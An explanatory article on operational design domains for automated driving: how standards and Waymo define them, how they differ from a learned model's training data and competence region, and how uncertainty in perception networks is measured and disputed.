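# Operational design domains and uncertainty inside them in automated driving

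## What an operational design domain is

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions for which engineers have designed an automated driving system (ADS). These conditions may include road type, speed, weather, time of day, geographical area and traffic. An ADS is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task, at least within its ODD, such as the sensors, computers and programs of a driverless taxi. The idea began in the car industry, but Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, note that the European Union's aviation safety agency now applies a similar definition to any system based on artificial intelligence.

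An ODD describes the world outside the vehicle in words and a few numbers. The vehicle's software learned much of its behaviour from recorded examples, and no collection of examples contains every situation that description covers. A vehicle can therefore satisfy every condition in its ODD and still meet a scene that its software handles badly.

### The definition

The usual definition comes from SAE International, an association of engineers in the vehicle and aerospace industries. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016, defines the ODD as the operating conditions under which a system or one of its features "is specifically designed to function". These include limits of environment, geography and time of day, and any traffic or road features that must be present or absent, but the list is open-ended. One of its examples is a vehicle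 that drives only within a military base, only in daylight and at no more than 25 miles an hour. Another is a lorry that carries parts from a sea port along one prescribed route to a distribution centre 30 miles away.

The April 2021 edition of J3016 appears to be the latest. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes a technically equivalent text, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), and still lists it in its first edition. Work on a successor began in August 2023, according to a project page of the German standards institute, DIN's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) call J3016 the prevalent taxonomy today and argue for revising it because its terms do not match what drivers, manufacturers and policymakers understand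 or need.

A feature has one ODD, which may include many conditions. SAE International states that the feature will operate as designed only when all of them hold. Meeting every condition is therefore necessary, but the definition does not guarantee that the feature will then work as designed.

Weather and lane markings can change within seconds, and SAE International does not count every such change as an exit from the ODD. In one of its examples, a motorway feature that requires clearly visible lane lines reaches a short stretch where they have faded. The feature continues by using its digital map and the vehicle in front, and it prompts the driver to take over only later, when the lines stay hidden for longer. The ADS itself determines when a change requires a takeover request, so it detects an exit with the same sensors and software whose limits the ODD is supposed to describe.

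SAE International also sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, of which Levels 3 and 4 are relevant here. At Level 3, the system drives, but a person must stay ready to take over when it issues a request. At Level 4, no one has to be ready to take over. If a Level 4 system fails or leaves its ODD, it brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition by itself. This is a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Reaching it may mean stopping in the lane, pulling out of traffic or returning to a depot. Manufacturers assign the level based on what they designed the system to do, and SAE International holds that no set of tests could establish it conclusively. A system therefore keeps its level even if it performs badly on some roads.

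### How engineers write a domain down and use it

A second standard, ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), numbered ISO 34503, sorts the conditions in an ODD into three groups. Scenery is whatever stays in one place, including road types, lanes, junctions, signs, and road edges and surfaces. Traffic lights and movable bridges also count as scenery because their position is fixed, even though their state changes. Environmental conditions cover temperature, wind, rain and snow, particles in the air, light and data connectivity. Dynamic elements are the things that move, which are other road users and the vehicle itself.

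Each group divides into finer attributes, and whoever writes an ODD chooses how much detail to specify. Under ISO's rules, a broad attribute includes everything beneath it. "Rainfall" alone means all rainfall, so a manufacturer whose system can handle only light rain, below 2.5 mm an hour, has to state that limit. Likewise, everything inside a named zone is part of the ODD unless explicitly excluded.

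Conditions may also depend on one another. In ISO's example, a system has a top speed of 70 km/h in dry weather and 40 km/h in rain. Christensen and colleagues call the parameters and their ranges the taxonomy of an ODD, and the links between parameters its ontology. They consider many of these links almost impossible to define in advance, especially when they involve something as complex as weather. They regard every ODD as an approximation of the real conditions.

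Engineers first use the ODD to decide what the system must handle. A system built only for motorways, for example, does not need to deal with cyclists at a crossroads. Engineers then derive test scenarios from the ODD. Each scenario combines some of the ODD's conditions with a particular course of events, such as the behaviour of other road users. ISO asks for tests inside the ODD, across its boundary and outside it, where the system should not engage. It also asks for the set of scenarios to be compared with the ODD to find out how much of the ODD the tests cover.

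The third use is during driving, when the ADS compares the conditions around the vehicle with the ODD early enough to predict an approaching boundary. If the vehicle is about to leave the ODD, a Level 3 system can ask the person to take over, and a Level 4 system can bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. Either may also have a reduced mode, such as driving more slowly. While every condition listed in the ODD holds, the ODD gives no reason to hand over or stop.

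ISO acknowledges that in practice no ODD will cover every attribute of the place where a system has to drive, or everything that can occur there. Its remedy is an objective boundary and fallback manoeuvres for when the vehicle crosses it. This works for occurrences that someone thought to exclude from the ODD.

### Waymo's statement in California

An ODD can be short. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has filed a *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* with California's regulators, and the August 2026 copy is about two pages long, plus two maps. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles approved the ODD on 21 November 2025 for two vehicle models, the Jaguar I-PACE and the Ojai.

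| Row | What Waymo puts in it |
| --- | --- |
| Roadway type | All types and areas that ride-hailing and goods delivery can reach, such as freeways, highways, city streets, rural roads, car parks and driveways |
| Speed range | All speed limits |
| Weather | All rain, fog and other conditions, but for now no driverless operation with widespread snow or ice on the road |
| Time of day | All hours of day and night |
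| Dynamic operating parameters | Waymo may restrict some or all vehicles at various times, for example by hour, road feature or weather |
| Geographic area | The area on the maps, with or without a trained driver on board |

Only the weather and geography rows set fixed limits, and the weather limit excludes only *widespread* accumulation. As worded, the domain includes falling snow that melts on the road, as well as a single icy bend. Waymo adds that its system tends to drive more slowly as fog thickens or rain gets heavier.

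Some operational design domains are much narrower than others. According to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), the Level 3 systems that BMW and Mercedes-Benz brought to market in Germany worked only in good weather, on approved motorways and at up to 60 km/h until the makers recently raised the maximum speed. Customers found that the systems often switched off. *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (Božović, 2026) places Waymo's cars at Level 4. Their domain has hardly any such limits inside the mapped area.

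Waymo does not mention roadworks, flooded streets or police officers directing traffic, though vocabulary exists for at least roadworks. ISO lists mobile work zones and temporary road structures among its attributes, and one of the example domains in J3016 requires a freeway that is not under construction. SAE International names flooded roads among the conditions that might stop even a Level 5 system, which has no ODD limits, because a human driver could not manage them either. In ISO's terms, a police officer in the road is a traffic agent, a broad category that covers anyone who uses a road or pavement.

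These things appear to be inside Waymo's domain. Under ISO's rule, whatever an ODD statement does not exclude counts as inside, and "all rain" and "all roadway types" are about as broad as attributes can be. The inference is not certain, because Waymo wrote its statement under California's definition of an ODD, not ISO's. But a city street with a trench in it is still a city street, so the plain reading puts it inside. SAE International treats such a case the same way. In one of its examples, a Level 4 vehicle encounters unannounced roadworks within its ODD and cannot get past, and a remote worker sends it a new path. The example presupposes that a system can be inside its domain and still be unable to proceed.

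California's definition, which Waymo quotes, describes the ODD as the domain in which a system "is designed to properly operate". Like SAE International's wording, this describes what the designers intend. In its introduction, ISO goes further and describes the ODD as the conditions within which a system "can perform" the driving task safely, which is a claim about ability that needs evidence. Waymo describes part of its approach to providing that evidence. It completes a validation process before starting driverless operation in a new area and continues to monitor performance afterwards, but its statement includes no results from either.

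The row on dynamic operating parameters concerns the approved scope of operation, which is narrower than the ODD and covers the conditions in which the operator currently lets its vehicles drive. The state approves the ODD, but the company itself approves this scope. Waymo calls the scope its operating parameters and may change them, including the area, at any time for one vehicle or the whole fleet. If Waymo withdraws its cars from a district during a storm, both the storm and the district stay in the ODD. Waymo has designed the ADS to be capable of reaching a minimal risk condition if a car meets conditions outside the current parameters. If a trained driver is on board, the system also alerts the driver, who may take over and continue the trip.

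So a car can be inside its ODD but outside its approved scope. The filed statement does not give current values for the scope, so a reader cannot tell from it where or in what weather the cars are driving today.

### Models that learn from examples

A vehicle's behavior in the listed conditions depends on a chain of software. Perception turns raw measurements from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into lanes and objects, each with a type and a position. Prediction estimates where the moving objects will go over the next few seconds. Planning then picks a path and a speed. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), by engineers at the car-parts supplier Bosch, reports that deep neural networks perform remarkably well at all of these tasks and that developers use them especially in perception.

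A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Nobody writes down a rule for what a pedestrian looks like. People label images instead, marking a pedestrian here and a cyclist there, and a training procedure adjusts the values until the outputs agree with the labels as closely as possible. With *n* images x₁, …, xₙ and their labels y₁, …, yₙ, training searches for the function *f* that makes this average small:

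(1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

The loss ℓ is a number that grows with the size of the error. The standard average weights every image equally, whether a mistake on it would be harmless or fatal, so developers who want dangerous cases to count for more have to add weights or extra copies of those images.

Developers divide their labelled data into a training set, used to fit the network, a validation set, used to compare versions of it, and a test set, which plays no part in the fitting and is used to estimate how the network will do on the road. Abrecht and colleagues stress that all three are samples from the world, so the test result is only an approximation and may be biased. If the recording cars never drove past a certain kind of sign, that sign is missing from both the training and test data, and the gap won't show up in the test result.

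A perception network usually attaches a score to its output. For one region of an image, it might return "pedestrian, 0.92", with smaller numbers for the other types of object. The same fitted function produces both the label and the score. A score of 0.92 does not by itself mean that 92% of such detections are correct.

No step in this procedure takes the ODD itself as input. The network processes pixels, while the ODD is described in terms such as rain and city streets. Abrecht and colleagues point out that the possible combinations of pixels are practically infinite, which leaves the ODD as a coarse description in words, useful for deciding what data to collect. They give the example of a road sign that requires vehicles to stop and falls within the system's scope, but is of a kind absent from the training data. The network may fail to recognise the sign, and the vehicle may then drive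 on. The network may also mistake it for a different sign that requires a stop, in which case the error does no harm.

A driverless car on a city street inside its mapped area, at night, in the rain, with no snow on the ground, meets every condition in the statement. What can we conclude from that about how the system will drive?

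## The domain on paper, the training data and what the model has learned

If a car is inside its operational design domain (ODD), we can conclude only that it is somewhere its designers meant it to drive. How well it drives there also depends on what the training data contained and what the model learned from them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) shows the ODD, the training data and what the model has learned in one diagram. The diagram applies to any autonomous system with a learned model, but the paper's example is a car that detects traffic signs.

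### The regions of the diagram

The diagram is a set of nested shapes. In the notation below, ∈ means "belongs to" and C \ M means C without M.

- W is the world, meaning every situation the system could possibly meet.
- C = {x ∈ W : x satisfies every condition in the ODD}.
- M = {x ∈ C : the model represents x}. In practice, this requires training data that covered situations like x.
- C \ M contains the situations that belong to the ODD but that the data did not cover adequately.
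- B = {x ∈ M : the model gets x wrong}. These are gaps in ground that the data did cover.

If a manufacturer has developed the car for Europe, a Chinese traffic sign is outside the ODD, in W but not in C. A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the model may not learn it if only a few training images show it, and the sign is then in C \ M. The third case comes from the training settings, such as how fast the procedure adjusts the network's values. Engineers usually choose the settings that give the best overall score, but the resulting network may have failed to learn one particular sign, which is then in B.

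A good overall score can hide such a loss. If one labelled sign in 10,000 is of that type, a network that misreads it every time loses only 0.01 percentage points of accuracy.

The line between C \ M and B is less sharp than it looks in the drawing. Hodge and colleagues attribute C \ M to problems with the data and B to problems with learning, but elsewhere they also list insufficient data as a cause of B. Their rare European sign also appears in some training images, so it is not entirely missing from the data. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. More pictures of the sign may help with a data problem, while a learning problem calls for a change in how engineers train the network.

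A Level 5 system has no ODD limits, so C equals W and every error the system makes occurs inside its domain.

### Three questions about one situation

The regions do not have to be nested. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) work with three similar sets: the ODD, the inputs that follow the same distribution as the training data, and the inputs the model gets right. They note that the first two are unrelated in theory. They draw one inside the other only because developers generally collect data to represent an ODD they have already specified.

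Their own experiment shows how loosely training data can match an ODD. They trained a network to find the runway in images of an aircraft's approach, using a public dataset made for this task. Only 7,868 of its 12,212 training images, about 64%, were inside the ODD they had set. Before training, they removed the rest, which showed approaches from positions or angles that the ODD excluded.

The set of inputs that the model gets right corresponds to its competence region, the situations in which it performs well enough, regardless of the ODD. Dario and colleagues note that nobody can map this region completely, because that would require the true answer and the model's output for every possible input. The region's size depends on how good the performance must be. They accepted a detected runway only if the overlap between the predicted box and the true box was at least 70% of the total area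 the two covered together. The threshold in most applications is 50%, which would have given the same network a competence region at least as large.

Three separate questions apply to any situation. Is it inside the ODD? Is the input like the training data? Does the model get it right? All eight combinations of answers can occur. The examples below are for an imaginary car whose ODD is European city streets in daylight. Its developers trained it on recordings from those streets and added some from night drives.

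| Inside the ODD? | Like the training data? | Model right? | Example | Effect of an ODD check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A common stop sign in good light, which the network reads correctly | The car rightly drives on |
| Yes | Yes | No | A sign with plenty of training images that the network still failed to learn | The check misses the error |
| Yes | No | Yes | A cyclist with a kind of trailer that no recording shows, whom the network still detects | The car rightly drives on |
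| Yes | No | No | A rare European sign that the network misreads | The check misses the error |
| No | Yes | Yes | A well-lit street at night, where the network finds every pedestrian | The car stops although the model would have coped |
| No | Yes | No | A dark street at night, where the network overlooks a pedestrian in black | The car stops, and the error does no harm |
| No | No | Yes | A Chinese stop sign, red and eight-sided like the European one, which the network reads correctly | The car stops although the model would have coped |
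| No | No | No | A Chinese sign with no European counterpart, which the network misreads | The car stops, and the error does no harm |

An ODD check determines only whether the car is inside its operational design domain. Even a perfect check therefore lets through the model's errors inside the domain, on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. It also stops the car in some places outside the domain where the model would have managed.

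How much an ODD check helps depends on how closely the boundary of the ODD matches the boundary of the competence region. In the runway experiment, the two hardly matched. Dario and colleagues tested the network on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in its training data, and it made errors on 20.2% of them. They then rejected every image taken from outside the ODD. This removed about a fifth of the images, but the network had handled most of those correctly. Their figures imply that the error rate on the remaining images was about 19.6%, barely lower than before.

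The figure from that result should not be applied to cars, because the check covered only the aircraft's position and angle, the network was small, and the 70% rule is strict. An ODD with limits drawn around a known weakness, such as snow covering the road, would probably separate good from bad performance better. But the experiment shows that a sensible-looking domain can reveal very little about where a model fails.

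For an ODD check to be sufficient on its own, the whole ODD would have to lie inside the competence region. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, express a similar requirement as a contract. For every input i,

A(i) ⇒ G(i, f(i))

where A(i) means that the input meets the assumptions about the domain and the system's setting, f(i) is the model's output, and G is the guarantee that this output must satisfy. They accept that some errors will remain in any realistic model. They therefore relax the contract and ask only that it hold with a high enough probability, given how often each input occurs in the domain.

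### Two meanings of "out of distribution"

Researchers often use one phrase for the first two questions. In the stricter sense, "out of distribution" refers to the training data. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022) defines it with a probability distribution p estimated from the training examples. An input x with label y is out of distribution if

p(x, y) < ε

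where ε is a small threshold. In plain terms, the training set has few or no examples in that neighbourhood. The definition does not mention the ODD.

Other authors use "out of distribution" to mean outside the ODD, and Hodge and colleagues use it both ways in the caption of their diagram. They call everything beyond C out of distribution with respect to the ODD, and C \ M and B out of distribution with respect to the model. Including B is odd, because B lies inside M, which the same caption calls in-distribution. The phrase then covers a car that has left its domain, an unfamiliar input, and a mistake on a familiar input.

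*Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving* (2023) uses "out of domain" interchangeably with "out of distribution" and defines both by the training data. A reader who knows the term "operational design domain" could easily take "out of domain" to mean outside the ODD. Dario and colleagues try to remove the overlap by reserving "out of distribution" for inputs that are inside the ODD but unlike the training data. It is simpler to say "outside the ODD" when an ODD condition is not met, and "out of distribution" when an input is unlike the training data, whether or not it is inside the ODD.

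The confusion can make test results misleading. Suppose a company reports that its detector of unfamiliar inputs catches 95% of out-of-distribution signs. If it tested a European car with Chinese signs, the figure doesn't measure how well the detector catches rare European signs, which are the ones the car will encounter.

Neither sense of the phrase means "unsafe". Hodge and colleagues criticise researchers who equate the two, pointing out that a system can handle an unknown situation safely. They repeat an example from earlier work about a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. It should work just as well under a black ceiling, but neural networks often become highly uncertain there, even though the colour is irrelevant to the task.

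### Why the boundaries differ

*Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) notes that the categories of an ODD are concepts that give engineers a shared vocabulary. A network, however, receives only numbers. One frame from a camera with 1,920 by 1,080 pixels and three colour values per pixel is an array of about 6.2 million numbers, none of which individually represents rain or a city street.

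Burton and Herd distinguish a semantic level of concepts from a syntactic level of input values. They write that even "pedestrian" is an emergent phenomenon relative to the pixels. It exists only as a pattern across many values.

Distances on the two levels can differ. The black ceiling is a trivial change to a person, but it alters a large share of the pixels. Conversely, Hodge and colleagues note that objects with quite different meanings may have a similar shape or texture, which makes them hard to tell apart for a model that has learned such features.

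The same ODD can also produce different sensor data. Abrecht and colleagues separate the distribution of things in the domain, such as weather and road users, from the distribution of the data that each sensor delivers. A camera and a lidar on the same car encounter the same weather and road users, but their data are distributed differently. As a camera ages, its images can drift away from those in the training set while every condition in the ODD still holds.

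Developers can partly connect the ODD to their training data by sorting their recordings under the ODD's headings. In the interviews reported in *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), one participant said that this shows which data are missing and so guides further collection. Another warned that some of the data an ODD calls for are very difficult to collect. Sorting also reveals only the gaps that correspond to a heading. For example, a folder for pedestrians at night in the rain may hold 10,000 images and look complete even if every person in it is an adult standing upright.

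More headings would help only up to a point. Dario and colleagues observe that engineers mostly turn to machine learning because they cannot specify the domain well. If someone could write down exactly which arrays of numbers show a pedestrian, an ordinary program could detect pedestrians.

Ryan and McDermid make a more radical argument in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, a position paper for the 2024 SAFECOMP conference on computer safety. They say a written domain works for conventional machines for two reasons. First, engineers can build physical parts to work throughout it, for example over a range of temperatures, and simple sensors can show when the machine leaves that range. Second, a human operator understands the domain in much the same way as the designers do and can step in. They argue that neither reason applies to a learned model in an autonomous system. They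 conclude that tests built around the human description will create false confidence, and that a tighter description with more data will at best close a few more gaps.

They propose that engineers keep using the written domain to design the model, then examine the trained model to find out where it actually works. The rest of the system could then compensate for the gaps. Engineers would retrain the model only when a gap is dangerous and they have no better way to handle it. Translating what they find inside the model into terms that a safety engineer can use would be difficult. Each round of training may also move the gaps, so part of the safety work would have to start again. The two authors say they are unsure how feasible this is.

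Ryan and McDermid's evidence is thin, consisting of a photograph in which a widely used network labelled street art on a building as a bus, and a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, when a test car's software kept changing its classification of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. Their general point that the two boundaries differ is still sound, and the runway experiment supports it with numbers. Their claim that effort on the written domain is largely misplaced is harder to accept, because without a written domain nobody would know which data to collect or where the car should stop. They also call the model's competence region its "actual ODD", which is confusing because an ODD is by definition what the designers intend.

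### How engineers arrive at an ODD

The written boundary of the domain also has problems. In *Setting AI in context*, Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues (2022) investigated how people at a supplier of sensor systems define the conditions for automated driving. They interviewed 13 people for about an hour each. Seven worked for two suppliers in Sweden and the United States, four for car makers in Sweden, China and Japan, one for a Japanese research company and one for the Swedish transport authority. The researchers grouped the statements into themes, which three other researchers checked independently. Four of the interviewees then discussed the themes in a focus group, and the published list of challenges includes only those that a majority endorsed.

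Interviewees complained about vague wording. They could not say what "in good weather conditions" means, and such phrases make ODD descriptions hard to compare. They also knew of no standard method for deciding whether an ODD is complete, and they disagreed on how to start defining one. One derived the ODD from the intended use, while another started with an ODD and adjusted it and the uses "back and forth" until they matched. Most thought the definition in J3016 was incomplete, mainly because it leaves out the state of the vehicle itself, including what its sensors can do.

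Another finding is that engineers often have to make assumptions about the conditions but do not record them as assumptions, so the developers who write the driving functions cannot tell them from facts. Those developers are also too little involved in defining the conditions.

Most of the interviews took place at one company, and the study predates ISO 34503. That standard gives numerical limits for conditions such as light rain, so the complaint about vague weather terms probably applies less now. A more durable observation by Heyn and colleagues is that when developers choose training and validation data, they limit the model to the conditions represented in those data, often without saying so. The car then has a second, unwritten domain, which is roughly the region M in the diagram of Hodge and colleagues.

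### Three hard examples

The three questions are not always easy to answer. A person crossing the road in an inflatable dinosaur suit is inside a city-street ODD as broad as Waymo's, which covers all hours and all rain, because someone in a costume is still a pedestrian. It is less clear whether the situation resembles the training data. Dario and colleagues distinguish shifts in the form of the input, such as different light or weather, from shifts in its content, such as a new type of object or an unusual feature of a familiar one. The suit is a shift in content, although the street around it may look ordinary.

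Whether the model's output for the dinosaur is good enough depends on how the car uses it. The label "pedestrian" may be unnecessary if the network detects a solid object and estimates its position and speed correctly. Abrecht and colleagues give a comparable example with electric scooters, which many datasets do not contain. A network would generally classify the rider as a pedestrian. The car might then brake for the rider, but it might also predict that the rider will move at walking pace.

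A stop sign with a sticker on it is inside the ODD, and if the sticker is an ordinary one, the training images may well include similar signs. But someone can also compute a pattern to mislead the network. Abrecht and colleagues describe how such a patch in the scene can make a network miss the sign, so that the car may not stop. Dario and colleagues class deliberate attacks as errors on inputs that are like the training data, because they have in mind changes too small for people to notice. A visible patch with a pattern that no recording contains could just as well count as out of distribution. The question of whether an input is like the training data has no definite answer until someone chooses a measure of likeness and a threshold such as ε.

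The last example is low sun on a wet road. Both conditions are inside the ODD, but the developers may have thousands of images of each and very few of the two together, with reflections across the lane lines. More images of that combination could help the network, except where the glare is so strong that the camera records only white and the lane line is missing from the image. Another sensor or the map might still supply the line. Any lane line the network returns from that image alone is a guess, whether its score is high or low.

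## What it means for a driving system to be uncertain

### Three meanings of confidence

When a network detects a lane line in an image washed out by glare, it gives the detection a score, which engineers commonly call the network's confidence. They also use "confidence" to mean the chance that an output is correct, or how sure they are of a claim about the system. The three can differ widely for the same detection.

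Suppose a network labels part of an image "pedestrian" with a score of 0.92. Its developers gather 25 test detections with scores very close to 0.92, check them by hand and find that 20 are right. The estimated chance that such a detection is right is therefore 80%, not 92%. Because the sample is so small, a standard 95% interval around that estimate runs from about 61% to 91%, so the developers cannot yet claim with much confidence that such detections are right at least 75% of the time.

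In a talk on *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton used a separate term, "assurance uncertainty", for a lack of confidence in the argument that a system is safe. It concerns the engineers' evidence and can't be calculated for a single camera frame.

A single detection is either right or wrong, so the chance of being right refers to a group of cases. Kläs (2018) concludes in *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* that engineers can check a single output against the truth, but can check uncertainty estimates only by comparing many of them with the errors that occurred.

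### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Researchers usually divide uncertainty by whether suitable training data could reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty could be reduced this way because it comes from what the model has not learned. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the input, so it would remain even with more training data.

*JUCAL* (2026) explains the difference between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty with an imaginary observer who knows p(y | x), the true probability of every label y for a given input x. Suppose half of all dark shapes 12 pixels tall at the far end of a street are pedestrians and half are posts. The observer knows this split exactly but still has only a 50% chance of classifying the next shape correctly. This remaining uncertainty is aleatoric. A network trained on very few such shapes also has too little data to determine that the split is 50:50,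 and this additional uncertainty is epistemic.

*A Comparison of Uncertainty Estimation Approaches in Deep Learning Components* (Arnez, Espinoza and colleagues, 2020) surveys methods for autonomous vehicles. It traces aleatoric uncertainty to sensor properties such as range, resolution and noise, and epistemic uncertainty to a dataset that is too small or does not represent the ODD well. Both kinds can be high while the car meets every condition in its ODD.

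### Model fit, data quality and scope compliance

Safety engineers often need to know where uncertainty enters, because that determines who can address it. Kläs uses a three-layer division that he developed with Vollmer, in which each layer adds to the one before.

Model fit covers the errors a model makes even on good data of the kind it was built for. Data quality covers the additional errors caused by poorer input, for example from poor light, low resolution or bad focus. Scope compliance is the likelihood that the model is being used within the scope its developers intended. It matters because test results only support claims about that scope.

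The table applies the division to the imaginary car from the previous section, whose ODD is European city streets in daylight.

| Source of uncertainty | Example inside the ODD | What the ODD can do about it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model fit | A common sign, in good light, that the network never learned to read | Nothing, because the sign and the street belong to the domain |
| Data quality | Dirt on the lens, or low sun on a wet road | Exclude some conditions, such as thick fog, if someone thought to list them |
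| Scope compliance | A sign that the authorities introduced after the developers collected their data | Exclude other continents, but not new signs on the same streets |

In the last row, scope and ODD mean different things, although they sound similar. Kläs's example of a scope is all valid traffic signs in Germany as a passenger car would encounter them in 2016. It specifies a year, which ODDs such as Waymo's do not. Kläs reports that Germany introduced, changed or withdrew more than 40 traffic signs in 2017. A car with "German roads" in its ODD would have stayed inside its ODD throughout, while its sign reader gradually left the scope that its test data described.

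The test data may be biased even when the scope and the ODD match, and no check on the car's surroundings during a drive would reveal the bias.

The three layers do not correspond to the aleatoric and epistemic kinds of uncertainty. Model fit includes both errors that no model could avoid and errors that more data would fix. Errors on blurred images come partly from lost information, but training the network on more blurred images may also reduce them.

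### Scores, entropy and disagreement

The score usually comes from a formula called softmax. A network that chooses among K labels first produces K raw numbers, z₁ to z_K, and softmax turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)]

With raw numbers of 4 for "pedestrian", 1 for "cyclist" and 0 for "car", the scores are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. Raw numbers of −6, −9 and −10 produce the same scores, because the scores depend only on the differences between the raw numbers. An object unlike anything in the training data therefore still gets a full set of scores, and one of them may be high. According to Arnez and colleagues, softmax scores fail to capture epistemic uncertainty and very often lead to overconfident errors, especially when the data have shifted away from the training data.

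Kläs describes another reason scores can mislead. Information about an image's low resolution does not help a network identify what the image shows, so training may discard it, even though it would give an engineer reason to trust the output less.

Entropy condenses a set of scores into one number:

H(p) = −[p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + p_K log₂ p_K]

Entropy, measured in bits, is 0 when one label has a score of 1 and highest when all labels have equal scores. With two labels, the maximum is 1 bit, and scores of 0.99 and 0.01 give about 0.08 bits.

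Entropy alone cannot show whether a network is unsure because the image is ambiguous or because it has learned too little. Engineers therefore sometimes train several networks on the same task from different random starting values and run all of them on each image. This is an ensemble. If M networks produce the scores p₁ to p_M, and p̄ is their average, then

H(p̄) = (1/M) × [H(p₁) + … + H(p_M)] + I

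The left side is the total entropy. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual networks, which researchers commonly interpret as aleatoric uncertainty. The second term, I, is the mutual information between the label and the choice of network. It measures how many bits of information about the label one would gain, on average, by learning which network to believe. It is zero when all the networks give the same scores and grows as they disagree more, so researchers commonly interpret it as epistemic uncertainty.

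Four networks that decide between "pedestrian" and "not a pedestrian" are enough to show how this works.

| Scores for "pedestrian" | Total entropy (bits) | Average entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

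The average score is 0.5 in the first two rows, so the total entropy is 1 bit in both, but it splits differently. In the first row, every network scores the two labels equally, while in the second, each network scores one label much higher than the other, but the networks differ on which. The third row is a mixture in which one network would reject the label that the other three accept, yet the mutual information is small.

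Suppose that the object in the last row is a life-size figure on an advertising poster. All four networks are wrong, but the total entropy is close to its minimum and there is no disagreement. The car may brake for the poster. If all four networks instead give a real pedestrian a score of 0.01, the three measures have the same values, and the car may fail to brake.

Such agreement is quite possible, because the networks share their training data and usually their design. If nobody in the recordings wears a certain kind of costume, all four networks lack training examples of it.

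### The dispute over the two kinds

Since 2024, several researchers have argued that the aleatoric-epistemic division is less clear than the formula suggests. One objection is that the boundary depends on what engineers choose to measure and model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) uses the example of a coin toss, which counts as chance until someone measures the coin's physical state well enough to predict the result. *JUCAL* makes the same point about adding measurements to the input. For a car that relies on a single camera, uncertainty about a lane line lost in glare is aleatoric. Adding a lidar that can still detect the line makes that uncertainty reducible.

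Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, object that researchers use each of these two terms to mean several different things. "Aleatoric" has referred to the spread of labels in the training data, the spread in the data used for evaluation, the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited training, and the average entropy in the formula above. The average entropy is only an estimate of the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited training, and it can be far off. The four scores of 0.5 in the first row of the table could therefore come from a truly ambiguous image or from four poorly trained networks that would all do better with more data.

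Their alternative starts from the decision that someone has to make. Uncertainty is the loss one should expect, given one's beliefs, after choosing the best available action:

h(p) = min over actions a of E[ℓ(a, z)]

Here z is the unknown truth, ℓ is the loss and E is the average under the beliefs p. Suppose the loss is 1 for needless braking, 1,000 for hitting a pedestrian and 0 for a correct action. With a score of 0.99 for "pedestrian", braking is best and the expected loss is 0.01. With a score of 0.01, braking is still best, but the expected loss is 0.99. Entropy is 0.08 bit in both cases, so it does not distinguish them. The approach requires engineers to put numbers on the losses, which is hard, but a vehicle that has to choose between braking and driving on already makes some such trade-off.

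Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty, as uncertainty that more data can reduce, contradicts its usual measure, mutual information. His example has two places and a hidden bit that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. All the training data come from the first place, where every label is a coin flip unrelated to the bit. The model must then predict a label at the second place, where the label always equals the bit. Mutual information there is 1 bit, the maximum, so the measure classifies all the uncertainty as epistemic. But no amount of data from the first place reduces it, so it does not meet the definition, even though a single observation from the second place would remove it.

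Young concludes that uncertainty can only be reduced by some particular way of gathering data. In driving, a car's domain might include a district that uses a local type of sign and where the recording cars never drove. More recordings from elsewhere might not help, but a few from that district would.

The extreme case differs from ordinary ones only in degree. Young shows that if a share η of the recordings comes from the second place, developers need on the order of 1/η recordings before the uncertainty falls appreciably, so a share of one in a million requires about a million recordings. Real networks may do better than the construction suggests, because what they learn from familiar signs often helps with unfamiliar ones.

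Young argues that disagreement within an ensemble is also an unreliable measure of ignorance. He proves that if training drives all the networks towards the same function, their disagreement can shrink to zero while epistemic uncertainty remains. When the networks instead fit a fixed dataset exactly, their disagreement depends on the scale engineers choose for the random starting values.

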